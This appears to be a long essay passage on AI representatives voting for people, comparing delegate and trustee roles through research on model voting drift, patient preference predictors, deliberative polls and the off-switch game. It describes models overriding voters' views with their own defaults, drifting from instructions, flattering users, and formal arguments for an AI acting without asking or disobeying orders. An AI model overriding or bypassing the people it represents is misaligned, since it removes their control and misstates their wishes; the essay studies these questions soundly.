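Suyash Fulay and three colleagues at MIT compared the two roles experimentally in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented American voters: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models then voted on behalf of each voter on 15 questions, each worded in two opposite ways. Ten questions were contested, such as universal healthcare and higher immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five, which covered school vaccination, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and carbon emissions.

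In the delegate role, the model predicted how the voter would vote. In the trustee role, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be if the proposal passed and if it failed. In one version it gave a score for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added these up with a discount on the future:

U(yes) = Σ αᵗ × u(yes, *t*), for *t* = 0 to 5

Here u(yes, *t*) is the score for period *t* if the proposal passes, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. U(no) is calculated the same way, and the vote is yes if U(yes) is larger. When α is 1, all six periods count equally. When it is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before.

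Suppose the representative scores the compromise for Ana at 30 in the first period, while money is short, then 50, then 60 in each of the last four. It scores a refusal at 50 in the first period and 45 in each of the other five. With α at 1, these invented scores total 320 for yes and 275 for no. With α at 0.5, the totals are about 83 and 94, and the vote changes to no. The vote switches when α is about 0.67, equivalent to discounting the future by roughly 8% a year, so whoever sets α decides how Ana votes. The 30-year horizon also poorly suits a tenant who may move out in two years.

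The other version used one short-term and one long-term score for each outcome:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

In this formula a higher α favours the present, the reverse of the first formula. One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it at 75 and 50. Her vote is therefore yes if the short term has less than half the weight, and no if it has more. As a delegate, Claude predicted she would vote no.

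The researchers also asked each model, without mentioning any voter, whether each policy would benefit society as a whole. Its answer is the model default. On the contested questions, the models voted in line with their own defaults more often as trustees than as delegates:

| Model | Delegate | Trustee with most weight on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
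| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The change was largest for voters who disagreed with the models. Among Republicans, agreement with the default rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while among Democrats it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000. Someone who shares the model's opinions might not notice which role it is playing.

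On the settled questions, the trustee votes moved towards expert opinion. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which as a trustee voted for higher tariffs in 97% of cases and, when the wording was reversed, for low tariffs in every case. Fulay and colleagues suspect the model was too weak to produce reliable scores.

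They conclude that a trustee improves decisions where experts agree and introduces bias where they don't. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models merely replaced the voter's opinion with their own. This would have moved them towards the experts too, because their defaults already matched the experts on the settled questions in 39 of 40 combinations of model and wording. The exception was Claude, which rejected the statement that genetically modified food should be allowed because it is safe, but also rejected a ban. To distinguish better judgement from the model's own opinion, researchers would need questions on which the experts agree and the model is wrong.

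The scores also leave out part of what people vote for. GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, an invented Republican in poor health, would oppose a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. Acting as her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and scored having no pension at 50 and 40. The pension scored higher over both periods, so the trustee would support it at any value of α, and the disagreement was not about the time horizon. The scores reflected what Margaret would receive but not her view of what governments should do. Ana might likewise refuse a deal that saves her money because she thinks the landlord already owes his tenants working heating.

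A model generated the voters, so nobody could check the delegate's predictions against real people or ask them whether the trustee had served them well. Newer models have replaced the four tested, and their defaults may differ. But the drift on contested questions was no smaller in the more capable models. It was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o against 10 for GPT-4o mini, and 15 for Claude Sonnet against 13 for Claude Haiku. Fulay and colleagues warn that if AI systems widely adopted the trustee role, much decision-making power could pass to the companies that provide the models. They want any such role made explicit to users.

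### Patients who can't be asked

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes medicine's two standards for deciding on behalf of a patient who has lost the capacity to decide. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate (usually a relative) chooses what the patient would have chosen. Under best interests, the surrogate chooses what most promotes the patient's well-being. These correspond to the delegate and trustee roles. In many countries substituted judgement is the guiding principle, and according to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, surrogates may not simply do what they think would be best.

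Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients would choose. Researchers usually measure their accuracy by giving patients who can still decide a hypothetical scenario, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asking the surrogate separately to predict the patient's choice. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, and those whom patients had chosen themselves did no better than legally assigned next of kin. Discussing treatment beforehand made no significant difference either. A later review of studies on dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%, with results from 33%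 to 100%. One of the studies it covers found that surrogates were more accurate after prior discussion, so the evidence on that point is mixed.

Many surrogates don't follow the official standard. In one study, mainly of white, educated American women, 78% focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in respecting their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own, and that some errors may come from differences in how much risk each partner would accept. Human representatives have biases too, but a relative's bias affects one patient, while a popular model's could push thousands of votes in the same direction.

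These errors prompted the idea of predicting patients' wishes statistically, which *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces to 2007. The paper credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal proposal in 2014. Their Patient Preference Predictor would use surveys to estimate what someone who shares the patient's age, sex, religion and other characteristics would most likely want. Critics objected that this fails to respect the patient as an individual, even if the prediction is correct. A devout patient may not share her congregation's usual views.

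Earp and others responded in 2024 with a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's writings and other personal data. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. A prediction based on her own words might help them, but it could also be wrong, and she could not correct it.

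*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) answers the critics of this proposal. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox had doubted that language models could overcome their inconsistency and sensitivity to wording. Starke and colleagues have since used somewhat different methods to build a prototype that was up to 70.6% accurate, about the same as human surrogates or slightly better. Starke and Jox also objected that a model can't understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understanding" means, and that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning.

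They concede that nobody can fully validate a prediction about a patient who can no longer answer. Illness may change even the patients who recover. The best available test is to compare how accurately predictors and relatives predict the answers of people who can still give them. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects the personalised predictor and proposes a different AI tool.

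In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors of patients' preferences. The other five would not use one, because they decided by the patient's best interests. But the surrogates tended to think that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made, which is close to Burke's position.

The medical debate is about people who can't be asked what they want, whereas Ana can be asked. When adult patients have capacity, doctors follow their wishes, and a surrogate has no say. If medicine is the model, an AI representative should follow what Ana has said about the question, or its best prediction of her choice if she has said nothing, and should turn to her interests only when it has no useful evidence of her wishes. Earp and colleagues add that a patient's preferences matter most where no treatment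 is clearly best. The comparable cases in the voting experiment were the contested questions, where the trustees drifted towards their own defaults.

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested using a predictor to fill in an advance directive while the patient can still approve or edit it. This approach would suit Ana particularly well. Her representative could show her its guesses about the rent before the meeting, so that she can correct them before it votes.

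### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "extrapolated volition" takes the trustee role to its extreme. As Fulay and colleagues summarise it, an AI would follow the values people would hold if they were better informed, more rational and had more time to deliberate. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that acts for humanity as a whole and is vastly more capable than a tenant's voting software, but the same reasoning can apply to one person.

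This view is appealing because Ana would refuse the compromise without knowing that the boiler will fail its inspection in spring. If her representative knew about the boiler and still voted no, she could later sit in an unheated flat and reasonably complain that it had followed her words but let her down. She can want to avoid mistakes that she would recognise as mistakes without wanting somebody else to rule her.

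The more the imagined Ana differs from the real one, the harder it is to check what she would want. If she reads the safety report, she is still recognisably herself, and her representative can test its prediction by showing her the report. Nobody can test what she would want if she were more rational. A relative might remember what a patient in a coma wanted, but nobody can remember what a perfectly rational Ana wanted, because she has never existed.

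There may also be no single answer to predict. In Low and Duys's example, the parent leaned for or against a social media ban depending on the agent's questions, which suggests that the order and framing of arguments can change someone's conclusion. Two equally careful extrapolations from the same Ana could therefore reach opposite votes. The model would have to choose between them, and its own default is the obvious fallback. In the voting experiment, asking about long-term welfare moved GPT-4o's votes 20 percentage points towards its default.

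Even a correct extrapolation wouldn't show that the actual Ana must accept it. She might regard her idealised self as a stranger with different priorities. If she would change her mind after a month's reflection, that is a reason to give her the month, or as much of it as the landlord's deadline allows. If she has read the report, heard the arguments and still says no, a representative that votes yes is relying on a version of her whom she cannot question.

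## When only the representative has heard the debate

Suppose Ana's representative goes into a meeting of the invented tenants' association to argue for the counter-offer. Her neighbour Tomas's representative then reports that Tomas has a lung disease and that another winter in a cold flat could put him in hospital. A counter-offer would mean weeks of talks with the landlord and probably no new heating before spring, so Ana's representative switches to supporting the landlord's offer at the full rise. Ana is at work and doesn't know that Tomas is ill.

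Her representative has information she doesn't, as it did with the boiler report. But that report was about what a refusal would do to her own flat. Tomas's illness is a reason to put somebody else's needs ahead of her budget, and she has had no chance to decide how much it matters to her. Groups deliberate partly so that people will hear such reasons and change their minds, but here only the software has changed its position.

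The association could adopt one of three policies:

- **Hold the representative to Ana's earlier view.** If all nine representatives do this, the discussion can't change how anyone ranks the original proposals, and the association might as well have polled the households and skipped the meeting.
- **Let its position change with the debate.** The representative may then say things in Ana's name for reasons that have nothing to do with her.
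- **Send the arguments back to Ana, and change position only if she agrees.** This uses up the time that the representative was supposed to save her. The figures that Low and colleagues give for Habermolt come to about 15 opinions per agent. At ten minutes each, a user who studied the arguments behind all of them would need two and a half hours.

The first policy costs little if people rarely change their minds in a debate, and a lot if they often do.

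### How far people move when they deliberate

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss the issue, and ask the same questions again.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals. They met in moderated groups of about 13, and between these meetings they questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Their briefing papers gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10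 in private and never had to reach a joint decision, which reduced the pressure to agree with the group. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part.

Some of the changes were very large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. Republican support for DACA, a programme that protects people whose parents brought them into the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. But neither party's average rating of a proposal to tax capital gains like wages moved much, and Republicans were no more favourable towards a Green New Deal afterwards. The control group changed very little, so by Sunday the participants held noticeably different views from the public they came from.

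On the refugee question, 65 out of every 100 Republicans supported the cut beforehand and 34 did afterwards, so at least 31 of the original 65 supporters, or 48%, must have stopped supporting it. Under the first policy, a representative would have held all 65 to their earlier view and been wrong about nearly half of them by the end of the weekend. The same policy might have done little harm on capital gains, although an average can stay steady while people move in opposite directions.

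Sending Ana the arguments wouldn't fully make up for her absence. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier deliberative polls tested information separately from discussion, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. If Ana reads about Tomas on the bus and still says no, she might have said yes had she been at the meeting. Her answer shows what she wants now, which is a good reason to follow it, but not what she would have concluded after an evening of discussion with her neighbours.

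The changes may not last either. According to PolicyEd (2022), participants in America in One Room eventually went back to their old views. Ana would pay the higher rent for years, so even a perfect prediction of her view at the end of the meeting could be a poor guide to what she would accept by the summer.

### Why an AI representative changes its position

The control group in Dallas makes it likely that the weekend itself changed people's minds. An AI representative, however, may change position for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research on how models lose the roles users assign to them, including a study in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation. The suspected cause is that the original instruction has less influence as the conversation gets longer.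 Another study found that models' responses gradually stopped reflecting what users had told them and returned to the defaults. Ana's interview notes work as an instruction of this kind, and nine representatives could easily exchange eight rounds of messages in one evening.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of a discussion from a model's own tendencies. The researchers gave each of ten agents a one-sentence persona and a stance on subsidies for electric vehicles, from −1 (wasteful) to +1 (urgent). Every agent read every other agent's statements. Six models drifted from their assigned stances in different ways under the same conditions. The researchers also ran the agents without any discussion and compared the two:

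social drift = drift with discussion − drift without discussion

In an invented example, Ana's representative starts at −0.6 on the full rise and ends the meeting at +0.2, a drift of 0.8. If it instead restates its position the same number of times with no neighbours present, it ends at −0.3, a drift of 0.3. The discussion therefore accounts for 0.5 of the 0.8.

The 0.5 could still reflect conformity rather than persuasion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that AI agents can produce varied, well-reasoned arguments that respond to one another even when their opinions don't match those of the population they are meant to represent. So a transcript that reads like a good debate is weak evidence that anyone in it spoke for the absent person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title states its main finding,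 the researchers told some of the AI judges to start from an assigned belief and revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The association would give Ana's representative roughly the same instruction under the second policy.

A representative can also be too stubborn. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), agents strongly resisted giving up a "yes" on questions of values and opinions. An agent's position was easier or harder to change depending on whether it had started from yes or no. According to the study, such agents could hinder consensus. If Ana's representative behaves this way, the wording of the question could affect whether Tomas's illness changes its vote.

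The association can check some of this without asking Ana. It can run her representative again with no messages from the neighbours, and then with every message except those about Tomas. If the representative backs the full rise in either run, his illness was not needed to change its vote. If it backs the rise only when it reads about Tomas, the association knows that those messages made the difference, but not whether Ana would agree.

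### Lafont's objection to blind deference

Citizens' assemblies raise the same problem for a whole country. A randomly chosen group studies an issue, changes its mind, and recommends something that many people outside the group would reject. Some theorists think those people should trust the recommendation. The philosopher Cristina Lafont disagrees. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she answers critics of her book on the subject.

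She accepts that citizens have to delegate many decisions, but she objects to "blind" deference, meaning deferring to somebody without any reason to expect them to decide as you would if you had thought about the question with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, and she thinks a citizen who follows an assembly's majority just because it is the majority does too. Random selection may make the assembly as a whole resemble the public, but if the assembly splits, the citizen has no more reason to think that the majority shares her values than that the minority does.

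Lafont also worries that deferring to the assembly can make a proposal's opponents appear far more isolated than they are. She imagines a referendum in which people with no view of their own vote as the assembly recommended, so that a proposal wins 80% of the vote instead of 65%. AI representatives that change position together could create the same impression in Ana's building, where a near-unanimous vote might include several households that have never heard the arguments.

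Defenders of citizens' assemblies have several answers. MacKenzie and Warren had already argued in 2012 that people can't form an opinion on every issue, and that those without one can reasonably trust an assembly. Jane Mansbridge, a political theorist at Harvard, argues that deference isn't blind if citizens authorised the body and can take its power back. Lafont replies that by this standard, people who authorised a dictator would live in a democracy as long as they could change their minds later. Her reply seems to overlook that people have some control over how others use a power if they can really withdraw it at any time. But that control helps Ana very little if she can only withdraw the power after the vote.

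The political theorist Robert Goodin suggests that a citizen might have her own good reasons to defer, such as thinking that majorities are most likely to be correct. Lafont answers that a correct decision could still conflict with the citizen's values. She adds that "you may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." Adopting a view, she argues, means working out how it fits with everything else one believes, and nobody can do this for another person. For example, two people might both accept gene editing of embryos, one because they think it harmless and the other because they think its benefits outweigh its risks, and these reasons commit them to different things.

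André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg propose a compromise. Citizens could readily accept a recommendation that confirms their views, but should look at the arguments and other sources if it challenges them or if the assembly was closely divided. Lafont finds this advice sensible and doubts that it involves blind deference.

Fishkin answers that a government has to act on some version of public opinion, and that an informed majority is a better guide than an uninformed one. In a 2011 deliberative poll on Japan's pension system, support for moving to individual investment funds fell from 69% to 29% once participants had considered that they would bear the risk themselves. People who weren't there can judge this reason for themselves. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out that a deliberative poll still shows a hypothetical public will rather than the actual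 one. They think AI-generated accounts of what a group wants should help people think about a decision, but should not bind them.

Fishkin's argument is stronger for a government than for Ana's representative, which can simply ask her. A government can't ask every citizen to spend a weekend on pensions, so it has to choose between imperfect measures of public opinion.

Ana also has a better reason to trust her representative than Lafont's citizen has to trust an assembly, because it works from her own account of her priorities. As long as it applies those priorities to new facts, she isn't deferring blindly. But her notes contain nothing about what she would give up for a neighbour's health, so on that question she is in much the same position as Lafont's citizen. If she hears only that her representative now backs the rise, she can't tell what she has committed herself to. Its reason might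 have been concern for Tomas, the danger of cold flats to everyone, or the likelihood that the landlord would reject a counter-offer. The first might also commit her to helping pay for a stairlift next year, but the third wouldn't.

### Mansbridge on two-way communication

If Ana's representative just asks her to approve its new position, she can answer only yes or no. Mansbridge's account of representation gives the constituent a larger role. In *Lend us your ears*, a 2017 interview with Ros Taylor, Mansbridge argues that what people call two-way communication is usually two one-way streams, with constituents making demands and politicians making claims. She wants each side to respond to what the other has said, and calls this "recursive" communication. The slides for her lecture *Listening to One's Constituents?* (2017) break the representative's part into steps: listen, hear, respond by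 changing or by explaining why not, and listen again. Her chapter *Recursive Representation* (2022) includes mutual influence in the ideal, so a representative may try to persuade the people it represents as well as follow them.

In the invented example, the representative tells Ana about Tomas and says it now leans towards the full rise. She is sorry to hear he is ill, but her employer has cut her hours and she can't afford the increase. She asks whether the landlord could heat Tomas's flat first, or whether the better-off households could cover more of the rise this winter. Her representative takes both ideas to the association and comes back with the answers. If it had asked only for a yes or no, it would have recorded a no, and nobody would have considered either idea.

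All this takes time. Mansbridge (2017), in *Recursive Representation in the Representative System*, accepts that the demands may often be prohibitive and treats the idea as a standard to aim for. She observes that the most active and affluent political donors in democracies already get this kind of attention. An AI representative could make it much easier to provide for everyone else. A member of parliament has thousands of constituents, while Ana's representative has one and can talk to her at midnight after her shift. Ana would still have to read and think, and her neighbours would have to wait for her reply.

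Back-and-forth communication can also go wrong. Mansbridge gives the example of Donald Trump, who said that he repeated lines the crowd liked and tried something else when people looked bored. To the extent this is true, she says, he let the crowd shape him rather than understanding it. An AI model that has learned to please its user might similarly describe Tomas's illness in whatever way is most likely to win Ana's approval. Ana should therefore be able to read what Tomas's representative wrote and the replies, not just a summary by the system that has changed its position. Her representative should also ask for her view before giving its own, because of the influence that Fell observed.

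### The value of taking part

Even if a representative predicted Ana's views perfectly, she would still miss the meeting. Low and Duys regard this as the most fundamental challenge to their approach. They accept that much of deliberation's value lies in the process, because people sharpen their views and develop civic habits by arguing with one another. Those skills may decay if people send agents instead.

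America in One Room gives this concern some support. Stanford News (2021) reports that attitudes shifted as participants learned how a policy would affect other people in the room. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, said that they "began to see one another as human beings". PolicyEd adds that participants were more likely to take part in civil society in the long run, even though their policy views had returned to where they started. The event changed what people did for longer than it changed their opinions, and a representative that predicts only opinions can't reproduce that change in behavior.

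By staying away, Ana would also lose the chance to ask Tomas how bad things were and whether an electric heater would get him through to spring. At the meeting, he would have found out that her hours had been cut. Their representatives can exchange these facts, but the two neighbours may still pass each other on the stairs without mentioning them.

How much this counts against AI representatives depends on what people would do without them. Ana works evenings and wasn't going to attend anyway. Low and Duys want representatives for people like her, whom the process would otherwise leave out. She loses nothing by having one, and she gains a lot if its report prompts her to knock on Tomas's door. The objection is much stronger if neighbours who used to come to meetings start sending their representatives instead.

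We can't yet tell from Habermolt whether people get any of these benefits from reading about a debate afterwards. Low and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine whether the platform's process changes the people it represents. A user who changes their mind after reading the winning statement may have been influenced by something they read elsewhere, or may have come to think differently over a month anyway. An experiment could separate these explanations by recording people's views in advance, then randomly assigning them to see only the result, the result and the arguments, or nothing. If all three groups changed equally, the platform's reports would probably not be the cause. America in One Room had a control group for this reason.

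### Whether Ana's representative should back the rise

Suppose Tomas really is ill, and the test runs confirm that his illness changed the representative's vote. Whether the new position is Ana's then depends on what she has told the representative. If she had said in her interview that she would pay more to keep a sick neighbour safe, the representative would be applying her own priority to a new fact. She said nothing like that, so the concern for Tomas came from the model.

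Ana may want to help, as many people in her position would. But if her representative accepts the full rise for Tomas's sake, it is spending her money on him without her knowledge, and it can't be generous on her behalf. The trustee role wouldn't justify this vote either, since the benefit goes mainly to Tomas.

Holding the representative to her earlier view could also let her down. On the nine households' original rankings, her vote alone could change the result from the counter-offer to acceptance. She might later discover that her vote had kept the heating out of a sick man's flat for the winter, when she would gladly have paid if anyone had told her.

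Finding out is worth a few minutes of her time. While it waits, the representative can tell the association that Ana preferred the counter-offer when she last gave her view, and that she hasn't yet heard about Tomas. Her neighbours will then know how much weight to give her position.

If she can't answer before the vote, her earlier view is the better basis for her representative's vote, even though Tomas may have to wait longer for his heating. She formed that view herself, and she can still offer to pay more once she hears about him. It would be much harder for her to take back a rent rise that the landlord and eight other households had already accepted.

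## Who is likelier to be right, and when deferring pays

Ana's vote in the invented tenants' association depends partly on facts, such as whether the old boiler will pass its spring inspection and whether the new windows will save her more than the rent rise costs. If she and her representative disagree about such a fact, one of them is wrong, and their past accuracy gives some idea of which.

Suppose Ana answers yes-or-no questions of this kind correctly 60% of the time and her representative 80% (both figures are invented). Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the representative is no more likely to be wrong when Ana is wrong than when she is right. Multiplying the probabilities gives four cases:

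| | Representative right | Representative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana right | 48% | 12% |
| Ana wrong | 32% | 8% |

They disagree 44% of the time, and in those cases the representative is right with probability 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. If *p* is the person's accuracy and *r* the representative's, the general formula is

P(representative right | they disagree) = *r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *r*)]

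The result is below the representative's usual 80% because Ana's disagreement is some evidence that the representative has made a mistake. When the two agree, they are right 86% of the time (0.48/0.56).

In practice their errors will often overlap. Both may have read the landlord's leaflet, which exaggerates the fuel savings. If this raises the chance that both are wrong from 8% to 14% without changing either one's overall accuracy, the representative alone is right in 26% of cases and Ana alone in 6%, so the representative is right in 81% of their disagreements. But their agreement is now less reassuring, because they are right only 79% of the time when they agree. With accuracies of 60% and 80%, the representative could be right in as few as two-thirds of the disagreements, if the two are never wrong together, or in all of them, if it is wrong only when Ana is wrong too.

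Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to who is right on a particular question. Suppose a quarter of the questions concern Ana's own life, such as whether she will still be in the flat in two years. She gets 90% of those right and the representative gets 65%. On the rest, she gets 50% right and the representative gets 85%. Their averages are still 60% and 80%, but when they disagree about her own life, Ana is right 83% of the time. The representative could help by giving its confidence in each answer, as long as that confidence matches its accuracy, so that about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

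A second person can sometimes settle the disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgement on ten datasets, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People who saw AI advice that contradicted their first choice rarely changed their minds, even when the advice was correct. Decisions were more accurate when another person, judging independently, broke the tie. Ana could ask a heating engineer for a second opinion on the boiler, but the engineer couldn't judge how much she minds the cold.

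The calculation has no meaning for questions of pure taste. If the question is whether Ana would rather have a warmer flat or an extra £40 a month, the correct answer is whichever she prefers. She is right by definition, so *p* = 1, and the formula gives the representative a 0% chance of being right when they disagree. The representative's accuracy on such a question can only mean how well it predicts her preference.

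Because she doesn't always give the same answer, the representative can be right when they disagree. Suppose the right answer is the one she usually gives, and that she gives it 87% of the time and the representative gives it 75% of the time. The representative is then right in 31% of their disagreements, which might justify asking her again but not overruling her.

### The off-switch game

Whether the representative should act alone depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how likely it is to be right. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot should let the person it is trying to help stop it. The robot isn't certain what is best for that person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

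Put Ana's representative in the robot's place. It is considering a vote for the compromise, which it thinks has a 70% chance of being good for her, worth +10, and a 30% chance of pushing her into debt, worth −20. Leaving the compromise alone is worth 0. With these invented values, the expected results are:

- **Vote at once:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- **Leave it alone:** 0
- **Let Ana decide, if she never errs:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

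Ana approves the vote if it would be good for her and blocks it if it would be bad. Letting her decide is therefore worth 6 more than voting at once, which is the expected loss she prevents (0.3 × 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The game leaves out the time Ana spends on each question.

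Of course, Ana can make mistakes. If she errs at rate *e*, she blocks a good deal with probability *e* and approves a bad one with the same probability. Letting her decide is then worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.3 × *e* × (−20) = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. Ana needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss for her representative to gain by asking her. But the more confident the representative is, the less error it should tolerate:

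| Representative's confidence that the deal is good for Ana | Deferring is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 70% | 46% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 2% |

An overconfident representative will therefore stop asking too soon. Suppose it is 95% sure the deal is good when the evidence justifies only 70%, and Ana errs 15% of the time. It votes at once, which has an expected value of 1, when asking her first would have had an expected value of about 5.

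Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it has to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For adults, they use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

P(person allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

Here *U* is the action's value to the person, and a larger β means the person decides more erratically. If β is 10, Ana would block the good deal 27% of the time but approve the ruinous one only 12% of the time. Letting her decide would be worth about 4.4.

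Ana's error rate may also depend on her representative. If she approves whatever it recommends half of the time and judges perfectly the other half, asking her is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4. If she always approves, asking is worth 1, the same as not asking. There is evidence that recommendations influence people this way. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* developed a model in which people pay less attention as the AI they work with gets better, so a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions. As Ana's representative becomes more reliable, her approval may give it less information.

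In the game, the robot defers only because the person's choice is evidence of what is good for her, not because she has a right to decide. So even someone who accepts the moral case for the trustee role has a reason to want the representative to ask the person it represents, but that reason weakens as the representative becomes more confident in its own judgment. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a machine that has to estimate a person's preferences from her signals. When her rationality is limited, the machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

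Developers can't fix this by making the representative doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A representative that doubted every judgement would ask Ana about every sentence it wrote.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

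The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. But Ana knows that her employer has cut her hours, while only her representative has read the boiler's safety report. Garber, Subramani and colleagues showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that when knowledge is divided like this, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

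In their example, somebody wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is the old kind or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

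If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. She and the assistant do better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average. This is because old code can do little harm, and if asked, she would block it in the one case where it works well.

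But if the assistant can tell her which kind of code it has, she runs it only in the two good cases, which is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can decide alone with no loss. Ana's representative could send her the safety report and let her decide, or she could tell it about her hours and let it decide. Both are equally good in this theory, where only the result matters, but the first leaves the decision with her.

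A partial message is less reliable. Garber and colleagues found cases in which a limited channel between the AI and the person made the AI defer less under the best joint strategy, and others in which giving the person more information did the same. These results assume a single decision and a person who reasons perfectly, but they are still a reason for the representative to give Ana everything in the report that could affect her choice, rather than a one-line warning that the boiler "may fail".

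### The case against full obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that always follows orders gives up something valuable, because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. The robot could instead estimate what someone wants from all their past orders and do whatever fits that estimate best. Suppose Ana has read the report and tells her representative how to vote. If she has carefully chosen the cheaper of two equivalent options nine times and now tells it to vote for the more expensive one, she has probably misread the figures.

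They measure the benefit of such independence as the "autonomy advantage":

Δ = E[value of what the robot does − value of what the person ordered]

For a robot that always obeys, Δ is zero. Milli and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative for a robot that has a correct model of the person and acts on its best estimate of what they want. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. In their simulations, more erratic people eventually gained more from the robot's independence, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted because their orders were less reliable evidence of it.

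All this depends on the robot having the right model of what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues found that when the model left out something the person cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model instead included irrelevant considerations, the robot obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend including too many considerations rather than too few.

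Ana's representative is most likely to disobey her about the values of hers that it understands least. For example, its model of her might record how much she cares about rent, fuel and warmth, but not fairness. If she told it to reject a cheaper deal because the deal was unfair, nothing in the model would explain the order, so the representative would treat it as a mistake.

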